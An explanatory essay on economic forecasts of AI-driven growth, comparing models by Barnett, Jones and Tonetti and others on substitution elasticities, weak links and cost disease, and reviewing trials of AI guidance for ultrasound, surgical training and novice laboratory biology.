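These figures are for the size of the economy, not its yearly growth. Doubling over ten years means growing about 7% a year, which is more than three times the usual American rate but far from explosive. An economy growing 30% a year would use up Barnett's low-case gain in about two and a half years. After that, output could grow only as fast as non-computer work and the general level of technology. A tenfold rise over a decade means growth of about 26% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Changing σ alone could therefore turn a fairly slow forecast into a fast one.

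### Where the low values come from

Kording and Marinescu use the same kind of formula, with a physical sector in place of N and an intelligence sector in place of R, and set σ at 0.6. Each sector includes machinery as well as labour. If physical production stays fixed, output levels off however fast AI improves, which they call intelligence saturation. Kording gave Penn Today, his university's news service, the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person would probably do it a little faster, but the speed of their hands would still limit them.

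The two researchers say that no one has directly measured this elasticity. They borrowed 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers swap machines for workers, reasoning that machines are more like a physical input and workers more like an intelligent one. Barnett's 0.5 has even less to do with computers. Some studies use that value for how readily people swap food for other goods, and he chose it because other goods can't replace food for someone who is starving.

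Barnett treats σ = 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, but it's hard to see why σ couldn't be lower. However good the drawings are, someone still has to build the roof of a house, and a hospital ward still needs someone to turn patients over. At σ = 0.2, unlimited computer work would raise output by only 11% if nobody changed jobs. Barnett's estimate that output would double also depends on displaced office workers finding physical jobs worth taking. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise at first and later fall as automation pushes more people into the physical sector.

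### What the pandemic can and cannot show

Barnett thinks his high case is more likely, mainly because of the switch to remote work in 2020. Roughly a third of American workers began working remotely, yet GDP fell by only about 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that GDP should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Much of the fall may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. When he fitted the formula to American data since 2008, he got a σ of 12.9, which he says readers should take "with a huge grain of salt".

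Other sources confirm that the switch to working from home was large and that output held up well. The economist Davis reports that Americans worked more than half of all paid workdays at home in the spring of 2020. *Productivity and the Pandemic* (2021) reports that hours worked in advanced economies fell by 5.8% in 2020 and output by 4.7%, so output per hour rose. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021) estimate that hours at the workplace fell by 52% across several large economies in the second quarter of 2020, and that working from home roughly halved the fall in American GDP.

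Evidence from some other countries supports Barnett's argument less well. In Britain, 59% of the workforce could work from home, according to Axios' *How remote work affected the world's economic health* (2020), but GDP in the second quarter was nearly 22% lower than a year earlier. An economist whom Axios interviewed blamed Britain's high death toll, and the article adds that the country depends heavily on services. Both explanations are reasonable, and they show that many things other than σ affected output that spring.

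The bigger problem is that most of the people who went home kept doing the same work. If a firm's three payroll clerks start working from home while its seven plumbers go on mending pipes, the firm produces as much as before. The clerks were doing computer work all along, so none of it has replaced plumbing. But someone who records only where people work will see in-person labour fall from ten to seven, remote labour rise from zero to three and output stay the same, and will wrongly conclude that remote labour is an excellent substitute for in-person labour. Nothing in the firm's accounts shows how much it would produce with three hundred clerks and still only seven plumbers.

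An automation forecast needs R to mean work that people can do through a computer, wherever they sit. By that definition, R hardly changed when the clerks went home. The same objection applies to a more formal estimate. In *"Potential Capital", Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, Eberly and colleagues found an elasticity of substitution above 1 between tasks at home and tasks at the workplace. Their estimate suits their purpose, which was to predict how much work would move home as technology improved, but it has little bearing on whether an abundance of payroll clerks could replace a plumber.

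Evidence on work that couldn't be done from home points the other way. *Digital Resilience*, a study of firms during the pandemic, found that firms whose staff could work from home did better, especially in non-essential industries, where they needed home working to keep operating at all. A restaurant that had to close its dining room could not replace the lost meals with more bookkeeping. Dingel and Neiman warned in their article against using their 37% figure to estimate output under lockdown, because there are probably "important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't.

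Even a cleaner experiment of this size would have been little help in estimating σ. Suppose lockdown had reduced non-computer work and left computer work unchanged. The formula implies that a 9.2% fall in output would then require a 13.3% cut in non-computer work if σ = 0.5, and a 13.9% cut if σ = 10. Nobody measured lost work accurately enough in 2020 to distinguish the two. For small changes, the effect on output is roughly the change in one kind of work multiplied by its share of the economy, whatever σ is. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use this approximation to estimate that making cognitive workers 30% more productive, with 60% of the economy in cognitive work, raises output by 18%. The elasticity starts to matter when one kind of work becomes many times more plentiful than the other, which didn't happen in 2020.

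Some of the damage may also not have shown up in GDP. Barnett notes that doctors moved appointments online and official figures may not have captured any decline in care. Schools are a clearer example. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that American districts that taught virtually did significantly worse than others, which makes it harder to count nearly all teachers as potential remote workers. Governments also spent heavily to support incomes, which propped up demand for whatever firms could still sell.

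Barnett also suggests another explanation, that output may have held up because a very large share of tasks could always be done remotely, and people had been commuting for a small gain in productivity. This fits the facts better than a high σ does. The choice between the two explanations matters a great deal for the size of the effect, although Barnett argues that it hardly matters because a larger share of remote tasks also gives AI more work to take over. If half of all work is computer work and σ is 0.5, output can at most double when nobody changes jobs. If the share is 60%, output can reach two and a half times its current level. Barnett's alternative explanation therefore supports a very large gain from automating computer work, but it removes the main argument for a tenfold one.

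### Skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett's other evidence comes from studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Remote jobs tend to need a college education, so he uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a rough stand-in for the elasticity between remote and other work. He relies on a review of 682 published estimates, most of them between 1 and 3. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) corrected those estimates for both biases and arrived at an average of 4, with a lower bound of 2. With an elasticity of 4 in the formula, a hundredfold rise in computer work would multiply output by about 26.

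The same four economists had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), they reviewed 729 estimates from 76 studies and put the US elasticity between 0.6 and 0.9. With those values, the same hundredfold rise would multiply output by only 1.8 to 3.7.

The reversal came from how the four economists judged two biases. Most studies in this field don't estimate σ directly. They measure how far the wage advantage of skilled workers falls when skilled workers become more common, which gives 1/σ. Errors in the data on worker numbers push that estimate towards zero, which makes σ look too high. The second bias is selective publication, since journals may prefer some results to others. In 2021 the economists concluded that this had also pushed the reported σ up, so both corrections lowered it. In the published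 version they concluded that selective publication had inflated 1/σ by more than measurement error had reduced it, so the overall correction raised σ. The published version deserves more weight because it has been through a journal's review. But the same team got answers on both sides of 1 from largely the same literature, so the estimate is a weak basis for a forecast of tenfold growth.

The number also measures how easily employers can substitute graduates for school-leavers, not how easily they can substitute computer work for other work. Surgeons, electricians and nurses are skilled, but AI on a computer can't do most of their work. A call-centre job may need no degree and consist entirely of computer work. Graduates and school-leavers can both do physical work, so swapping one for the other doesn't show how well an employer could manage with more computer work and no more physical work.

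### When the easy replacements run out

Even a correct estimate of σ for today's economy might not hold after a thousandfold increase in computer work. The formula assumes a constant elasticity to keep the mathematics manageable, but people would presumably make the easiest replacements first. A patient might accept a video appointment instead of a visit, and a company might replace a sales trip with an online demonstration. σ would look high until these easy replacements ran out.

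Suppose that AI could take over a quarter of today's non-computer work in this way with no loss of quality, and that σ is 0.5 for the rest. In early data, computer work would appear able to replace almost anything. But once AI had taken over that quarter, the remaining non-computer work would make up about half of today's economy, and output could rise to at most twice its present level. If everyone who used to do that quarter moved into the remaining work, the limit would be 2.7 times the present level. An early boom would therefore be poor evidence that the high case was correct.

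Barnett's point about research is a better reply to the low case than his point about the pandemic. Every figure so far keeps A, the level of technology, fixed, but much computer work is research, and billions of digital researchers might find ways to get more out of each hour of physical work. Barnett calls his assumption conservative for this reason and leaves the effect of AI-driven research to later models. To turn his low-case result of 1.9 into a tenfold increase, technology would have to make both kinds of work about five times as productive. That would take more than 80 years if technology improved by 2% a year, and ten years if it improved by about 18% a year.

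## Why do growth economists expect the remaining human tasks to hold growth back?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build the kind of model that Barnett left for later, in which automation speeds up research as well as production. Their main projection still has American income per person growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075. They attribute this to weak links, the necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of everything that depends on them.

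The idea is also known by an older name, the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993, partly with the space shuttle *Challenger* in mind, according to Conversable Economist. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, or O-rings, brittle, and one failure destroyed the whole craft in a way that better engines would not have prevented.

### People, machines and a fixed list of tasks

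Jones and Tonetti assume that making anything takes a fixed list of tasks, and that either people or machines can do each one. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil. They once did it by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. The output of task *i* is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and each ψ is their productivity at it. A firm switches a task to machines once the machines' productivity divided by their rental cost exceeds the workers' productivity divided by their wage.

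A machine can replace people completely within a task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Jones and Tonetti combine the tasks using the same kind of formula as Barnett, with many tasks instead of two kinds of work, and set the elasticity of substitution σ at 0.3. They take this value from studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. One review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Firms in the studies could also automate more tasks, so the measured elasticity should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. This reasoning is more careful than Barnett's use of a value from studies of food, but it still relies on evidence from an economy in which machines could do little cognitive work.

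Jones's favourite example is software. Suppose AI made software infinitely abundant and nothing else changed. If software accounts for a share *s* of GDP, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, and with σ = 0.5 the formula implies that infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, present this as a rule that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by that thing's share of GDP. The rule holds only when the share is small and σ is 0.5. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere, infinite software would add 0.9%.

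They apply the same formula to all the work a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. Making this work infinitely productive raises GDP by about 19% (they give 18%). The table extends the calculation to other shares.

| Share of GDP that becomes infinitely productive | Output at σ = 0.2 (today = 1) | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
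|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

Conversable Economist reports a similar result from the published version of Jones's essay, in which replacing cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs gives a 19% gain. That matches σ = 0.2. When σ is this low, automating the first half of the economy adds little, and most of the gain comes from the last few per cent. This is why economists who use such low values care so much about the tasks that machines can't do.

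These figures are for a case in which the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. Much of the benefit from automating computer work would again come from people changing jobs.

### What Jones and Tonetti infer from past automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines have improved by starting with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and extra machines don't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Splitting that growth between people and machines requires knowing how many tasks machines had taken over at each date. No official statistics track this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms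 had automated each one, decade by decade.

By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The 2023 share is much higher than the counts of computer work because they cover different tasks. The list contains tasks that businesses already had to do in 1950, many of which machines have done for decades, whereas the O*NET database describes the work that people still do. Between 1950 and 2023, machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

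As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this makes labour about 2.4% more effective each year (1.7% multiplied by 1/(1 − σ)). The measured gain was 2.3%, so people have apparently become hardly any better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti say today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

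Nearly all the TFP growth must then come from machines improving at the tasks they already do. Those tasks received about 35% of income over the period, so to produce this growth, machines had to improve faster than people by roughly 1.3/0.35, or 3.7, percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3.6 points. It is at least 3.2 points in every industry they examine, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

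The conclusion that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than people depends heavily on ChatGPT's count. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Setting σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the lead to 2.2. Jones and Tonetti put the minimum at 5 points in their January draft, where they described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results, and had lowered it to 3 by March. It is easy to believe that machines improve faster than people, since computers improved far more than nurses did between 1973 and 2023, but how much faster is uncertain.

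Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on a new task, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. On this account, a firm gains nothing on the day it hands a task to a machine, because the machine and the human labour it replaces cost the same at that point. The main benefit comes afterwards, as productivity in that task grows at the machine's pace. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a seminar the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

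### Cost disease

Better machines would have achieved so little in that frozen economy because of Baumol's cost disease. Suppose people always buy one shirt with every haircut, and each takes an hour of work to provide. If shirt-making becomes ten times faster, the pair takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and the same workforce can supply 82% more of both. A second tenfold improvement adds another 9%, and a third less than 1%, because the haircut still takes an hour.

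Barbers receive a growing share of spending, although they cut hair as they always did. Shirt-makers can now earn far more, so barbers' pay has to rise to keep them from leaving for the factory, which makes haircuts expensive compared with shirts. In the example, haircuts rise from 50% of spending to 91% after the first improvement and 99% after the second. By then, growth depends almost entirely on the barbers. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described the constraint as "what's essential and yet hard to improve".

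The same thing can happen among the tasks inside a factory or a hospital. In the hypothetical economy where automation stopped in 1950, machines' share of income falls to almost nothing by 2023 because machines get so good at their old tasks that those tasks become nearly free. In the real economy, their share was still 42% in 2023 because they kept taking on new tasks.

Computers are their best real example. Although computing power has grown, the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. This is evidence for a σ below 1, and it is stronger than any evidence Barnett has for a high σ. But for most of that period, people had to write explicit instructions for every task a computer did, so the figures are weaker evidence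 about machines that can learn a task for themselves.

### Projections to 2075

The forward-looking part of the model adds a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines more productive at every task. Machines then become the cheaper option for more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Because research uses ordinary output, automating the production of goods also automates research. But ideas become harder to find. After the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

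Jones and Tonetti run the model forward from 2020 at two speeds of machine improvement. The slower speed continues the historical rate for private business, and the faster one applies the historical rate for computer manufacturing to the whole economy. For each speed, they consider three outcomes: machines eventually do every task, a few per cent of tasks stay human for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

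| | History continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth per year | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but the path looks ordinary for 75 years | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

If the historical pattern continues, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. Jones's May slides give slightly higher figures for this scenario, with growth later reaching 3.0%. They change the fast projection more, raising growth in 2040 from nearly 10% to 13%. At the last date marked on the income chart, people are 23.5 times as rich as the old trend implies, compared with 7.4 times in the March draft. That estimate tripled within two months, which suggests that these later figures are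 very uncertain.

The very long run is even less certain. In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, long-run growth depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. They calculate that Φ is 0.95 if historical trends continue and 2.06 at computer speed. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 would imply 9%. The January draft included a version of the slow case in which growth did explode. All these versions look almost the same until about the end of the century, which is the more useful result for questions about the next 50 years.

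The fast projection is also a poor guide to calendar dates. It starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, because it wrongly assumes that machines everywhere were already improving as fast as computers. The projection is better read as a claim that weak links hold off the growth explosion for almost 40 years, even after every machine starts to improve that fast.

The slow projection assumes that machines keep taking over human tasks of all kinds, both computer-based and physical, at about the historical pace, which speeds up only gradually. It therefore doesn't describe a world in which AI soon does most computer work, either. The 19% calculation is closer to that case. If AI took ten years to automate all computer work, a 19% gain would add about 1.7 percentage points to growth in each of those years. Growth of nearly 4% a year for a decade would be exceptional by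 American standards, but it would end with the decade unless AI had by then begun to automate the remaining tasks or made research much more productive.

### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

Jones and Tonetti give these examples of tasks that people may still do for several decades: calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. All but the negotiation clearly require someone to be physically present, yet their model has no separate category for physical work. The economist Marc Bara adds one to a model by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. In Restrepo's version, wages end up equal to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

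Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, keeps that framework but assumes physical tasks need much more computation than cognitive ones. This assumption is his reading of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people and hard for machines. In his numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

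The gap between Bara's two dates comes from one assumed ratio. He sets the computation that replaces an hour of human work at 10¹⁴ operations for cognitive tasks and 10²¹ for physical ones, which is ten million times as much. He also assumes that computing power grows by about 22% a year, so a ten-million-fold increase takes 80.6 years (ln 10⁷ / 0.2), which is the entire gap. The estimates he cites imply ratios from a hundred to ten million, so his example uses the top of the range. The gap would shrink to 23 years if the ratio were a hundred, or if it stayed at ten million but computing power doubled every year.

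The dates mean little, because the example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people. Bara also counts only computation, so the model leaves out Lee's worry about robots with worn-out motors or weak hands.

His example also shows, though he does not emphasise it, that late robots produce slow growth only in combination with a low σ. He sets σ at 1, so extra cognitive work keeps raising output even when physical work does not increase. In the 80 years between his two dates, computing power grows by about 22% a year and cognitive work accounts for half of output, so the economy grows by roughly 10% a year while people still do every physical task. Bara's own conclusion is that workers keep about half of all income in wages as long as people do the physical work.

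### McCluskey's reply: robots by 2030

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, found much of Jones's talk on AI and growth sensible. But he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, and he reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later.

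The date he attributes to Jones is too early. In the slow projection, growth looks ordinary for 75 years even in the version with complete automation, so general-purpose robots that could do everything would have to arrive around the end of the century. If automation moves at computer speed, it is complete shortly before 2060. The two men's dates are therefore at least 25 years apart.

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of the listed tasks in 2023. Cutting that to 1% by 2030 would require machines to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year. The historical rate is one in sixty a year, and about one in twenty-four in computer manufacturing. McCluskey therefore needs a much larger departure from the historical rate than the one Jones and Tonetti label a break with the past.

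McCluskey argues that earlier machines each did one job, and engineers had to start again for the next. About a decade ago, he says, AI began to carry what it had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on past automation, and AI's progress at computer work since 2023 supports it. McCluskey also says that the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures mostly on software, will generalise to robots. That extension to physical work is the disputed step, and he gives little argument for it.

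Jones gives the history of self-driving cars as a reason for caution. In 2005, robot cars competed in a desert race organised by the American defence agency DARPA, and more than 20 years later humans still do most of the driving. But his view of the distant future is close to the fast camp's. In his slides he writes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that growth could explode, "but slowly".

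### Coey's reply: the model leaves out what is new about AI

Coey objects instead that a growth economist could have built the same model ten years ago. He was responding to the January draft, in which output in 2040 is 4% higher than on a constant growth path. He says it omits several things, including a digital workforce that grows through investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, human labour grows by 1% a year and barely improves, which holds everything else back. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that companies could expand as fast as they could pay for it.

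This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model already accumulate through investment and can already replace people entirely at a task. Digital workers would be another kind of machine, and they would matter because they could do tasks that older machines could not. That makes a large difference for computer work. But a digital worker without a body has zero productivity at rewiring a building, so even a billion of them would not reduce the shortage of electricians.

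Coey's objection to treating tasks as separate is more serious. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, never both together, so a better computer can't make a person better at a task that remains human. The model would split an electrician's visit into tasks such as finding the fault, looking up the wiring diagram and fitting the cable, and a better computer would improve only the tasks it took over. But an electrician with an AI watching through a camera may also fit the cable faster and make fewer mistakes. If AI could raise people's productivity at the remaining tasks by 3% a year, instead of the 0.5% that Jones and Tonetti assume, the minimum growth rate would be much higher, even if those tasks were never automated.

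Coey also points out that inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Jones himself argues that weak links earn high returns, which would give inventors the incentive. But companies have always had most to gain from automating their costliest tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that those were automated first. Human engineers were already trying to remove bottlenecks when they achieved the 1.7% a year. To beat that rate, AI would have to make their work faster or cheaper, which is plausible for design and harder to judge for building and testing. Coey proposes changing the equation for research so that inventors target bottlenecks, and adding a separate stock of AI ideas that could improve AI itself. He quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", but has not built one with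 these changes.

### If robots come early

The projections of 2.5% growth in 2075 and of a growth explosion shortly before 2060 both depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. If robots could do nearly all of those tasks by 2030, both projections would be obsolete. McCluskey is right that σ would then matter much less, because the tasks in short supply would no longer depend on human labour.

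Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, the robots would not make growth explosive at once. Using their figures for investment and wear, and assuming robots start out only just cheaper than people, growth would begin at about 7% a year if machines improved at the historical rate, or 13% if they improved as fast as computers. At the computer rate, growth would pass 30% after about five years, while at the historical rate it would still be around 17% after ten. McCluskey's forecast for 2040 therefore requires the robots to improve rapidly as well as start early.

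If robots arrived early, the findings about the past would still hold, because they cover 1950 to 2023. The estimate of what AI could add by automating computer work alone would also hold, but it would apply for only a few years. The weak-link argument would still hold too, with something other than labour as the weak link. McCluskey expects energy to be one limit after 2030, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and the pace of political change. The model includes none of these, so it can't show how much they would limit growth.

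Cost disease could also keep GDP growth low in a world full of robots. Suppose people insist on human kindergarten teachers, nurses and athletes, and that this work is 5% of the economy. With σ at 0.3, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise measured output to only 3.6 times today's level, and growth would then fall to the rate at which those people improved at their work. McCluskey replies that care for dementia patients and sport are not needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire", but this is a point about physical production, not GDP.

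## How far can AI speed up physical work before robots can do it?

Barnett, like Jones and Tonetti, assumes that office workers can move into physical jobs but that people get little or no better at those jobs. If AI made every hour of physical work ten times as productive, Barnett's low-case limit would rise from 1.5 times today's output to about 15 times, even with no new robots and no one changing jobs.

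Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, comes close to that number, arguing that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch what they do, advise each of them in real time, and use the recordings to improve whole factories and industries. It would also coordinate large projects and adjust the plans as work went on. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen before robot factories can build themselves, because it requires only better computer work.

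### The tenfold estimate

The calculation multiplies three gains, the first of which is in individual workers' productivity. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, which suggests that some are about twice as productive as others. Studies of output within firms compare workers with the average instead. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, the standard deviation was about 20% of average output. A worker three standard deviations above the average would therefore produce 1.6 times the average, though only about one worker in 740 is that good if output follows a normal distribution. A similar study gives 1.9 times, and Davidson and Hadshar use a factor of two.

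Productivity varies more between firms than between workers. Three papers imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, and Davidson and Hadshar use a factor of three. They go no higher than two standard deviations because better management can't quickly replace old equipment. Finally, office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up physical work, which Davidson and Hadshar think could easily double the number of people doing it. The product of all the factors is twelve, which they round to ten.

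| Source of the gain | Forethought | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| More people doing physical work | 2 | 1.26 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 3.2 | 15 |

The low and high readings use the ends of the note's ranges, except for the 1.26, which comes from Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced office workers move into physical jobs. Doubling the physical workforce would require half of all workers to be doing computer work today and all of them to switch.

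Multiplying the gains also assumes that they are independent. If the best firms are ahead partly because they hire the best workers, the calculation counts the benefit of those workers twice. It also assumes that the supply of materials can grow as fast as output. A furniture workshop with better-organised staff might triple its output, but it would need three times as much timber. Metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so directing their staff better would add much less. Most other industries depend on what these plants produce.

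Forethought gives no date for the tenfold rise. It says that firms could in principle adopt AI direction "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how people adapt, and that the benefits would arrive before anyone could build millions of humanoid robots. Even the low reading, a 3.2-fold rise, would mean physical output growing about 12% a year if spread over ten years, far above any slow forecast. But the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

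### How much better are the best workers?

David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected that the estimate depends on workers' output following a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output by much more than a factor of two. He argued that counting dishes cooked or parts assembled hides such differences because it leaves out quality, consistency and the ability to work on a larger scale. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies of manual jobs normally find bell curves, and that very unequal output is mostly a feature of elite knowledge work. Manheim said he had no data showing otherwise for manual workers.

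Some figures support him. *how much does performance differ between people* reports that in simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% of workers produce 3% to 3.7% of all output. That makes them at least three times as productive as the average, well above the 1.6 or 1.9 in the tenfold estimate. The post treats these distributions as bell curves, which can't be quite right. To give the top 1% a 3% share, a bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 75% of the average, and one cook in eleven would have negative output.

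A commenter on the post suspects that worker output follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If so, the best worker in 740 produces about 3.4 to 4.4 times the average. Using those numbers instead of the factor of two raises the overall estimate from 12 to between 21 and 26.

So Manheim's objection could double the estimate, but a bigger gap between workers may also be harder to close. An exceptional cook may owe a lot to years of practice, physical stamina or a well-equipped kitchen, and AI can teach only the method. In reply to Manheim, one of the note's authors doubted that even ideal coaching would bring unproductive workers up to the top 0.1%.

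### AI guidance for a single skill

Ultrasound scanning is a good test because software can judge the picture while a person moves the probe. To get useful pictures of the heart, the operator has to slide, tilt and press the probe on the patient's chest to find a series of standard views. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (2025), Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues tested software that shows where the probe is and where it should go, then records automatically once the picture is good enough.

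Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound received half a day's training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned 240 patients in New York and Bordeaux with the help of AI software, and experts scanned the same patients without it. Five cardiologists judged the scans without knowing who had made them. All of the nurses' scans were good enough for the four main assessments, such as the size of the heart's left ventricle and how well it pumped. For the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, 78% of the nurses' scans were adequate, compared with 98% of the experts'.

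The study didn't test nurses without the software, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. Staff of the company that makes the software were also among its authors. But it suggests how far AI guidance might expand the supply of a scarce skill. The United States has about 90,000 ultrasound technicians, and more than five million nurses and primary-care doctors who might learn to make basic scans this way.

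Other software has helped beginners less. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* tested a program that labelled the organs in abdominal scans and graded the picture. The 14 novices took 85 seconds with it and 53 without it, and their pictures were no better. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, novices looking for a standard view of the heart were also slower with AI and no more successful, but experienced users found the correct angle 60% of the time with AI and 37% without it. A label or a grade may mainly help people who already know how to correct the picture, whereas the nurses' software showed them where to move the probe.

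*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) reviews 31 studies of AI guidance and online teaching for ultrasound. It concludes that guidance can help novices get adequate images for narrow tasks, but few of the studies tracked patient outcomes.

AI has also taught surgical skills well. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 medical trainees practised removing simulated brain tumours for 90 minutes. Those who received live feedback from AI finished with better overall scores than those taught in person by an expert, though experts rated the two groups' technique about equally. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combined three trials with 281 participants and found no significant difference in technique between AI coaching and human teaching.

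A larger review, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 trials and 546 people. It found that AI-assisted training raised scores for surgical and other invasive skills by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average trainee to about the 71st percentile of people taught in the usual way. Trainees did not finish procedures significantly faster, and there was no significant gain in the trials that used language models.

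The surgical trials therefore support the part of the tenfold estimate that depends on newcomers. If AI can teach as well as an expert, office workers could learn a trade despite a shortage of instructors. The trials give less support to the idea that the average worker would produce twice as much, because none of them measured output over months of ordinary work.

### AI guidance for a whole job

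In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a much longer job. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Participants had no teacher or written procedures, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help beginners misuse biology, so the tasks, which included growing human cells and assembling DNA, stood in for the steps of building a virus.

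Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling.

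In the conversation records, the chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, which explains why they helped with some tasks more than others. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. According to a senior author's account of the trial (METR, 2026), 40% of participants never sent the AI a picture. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

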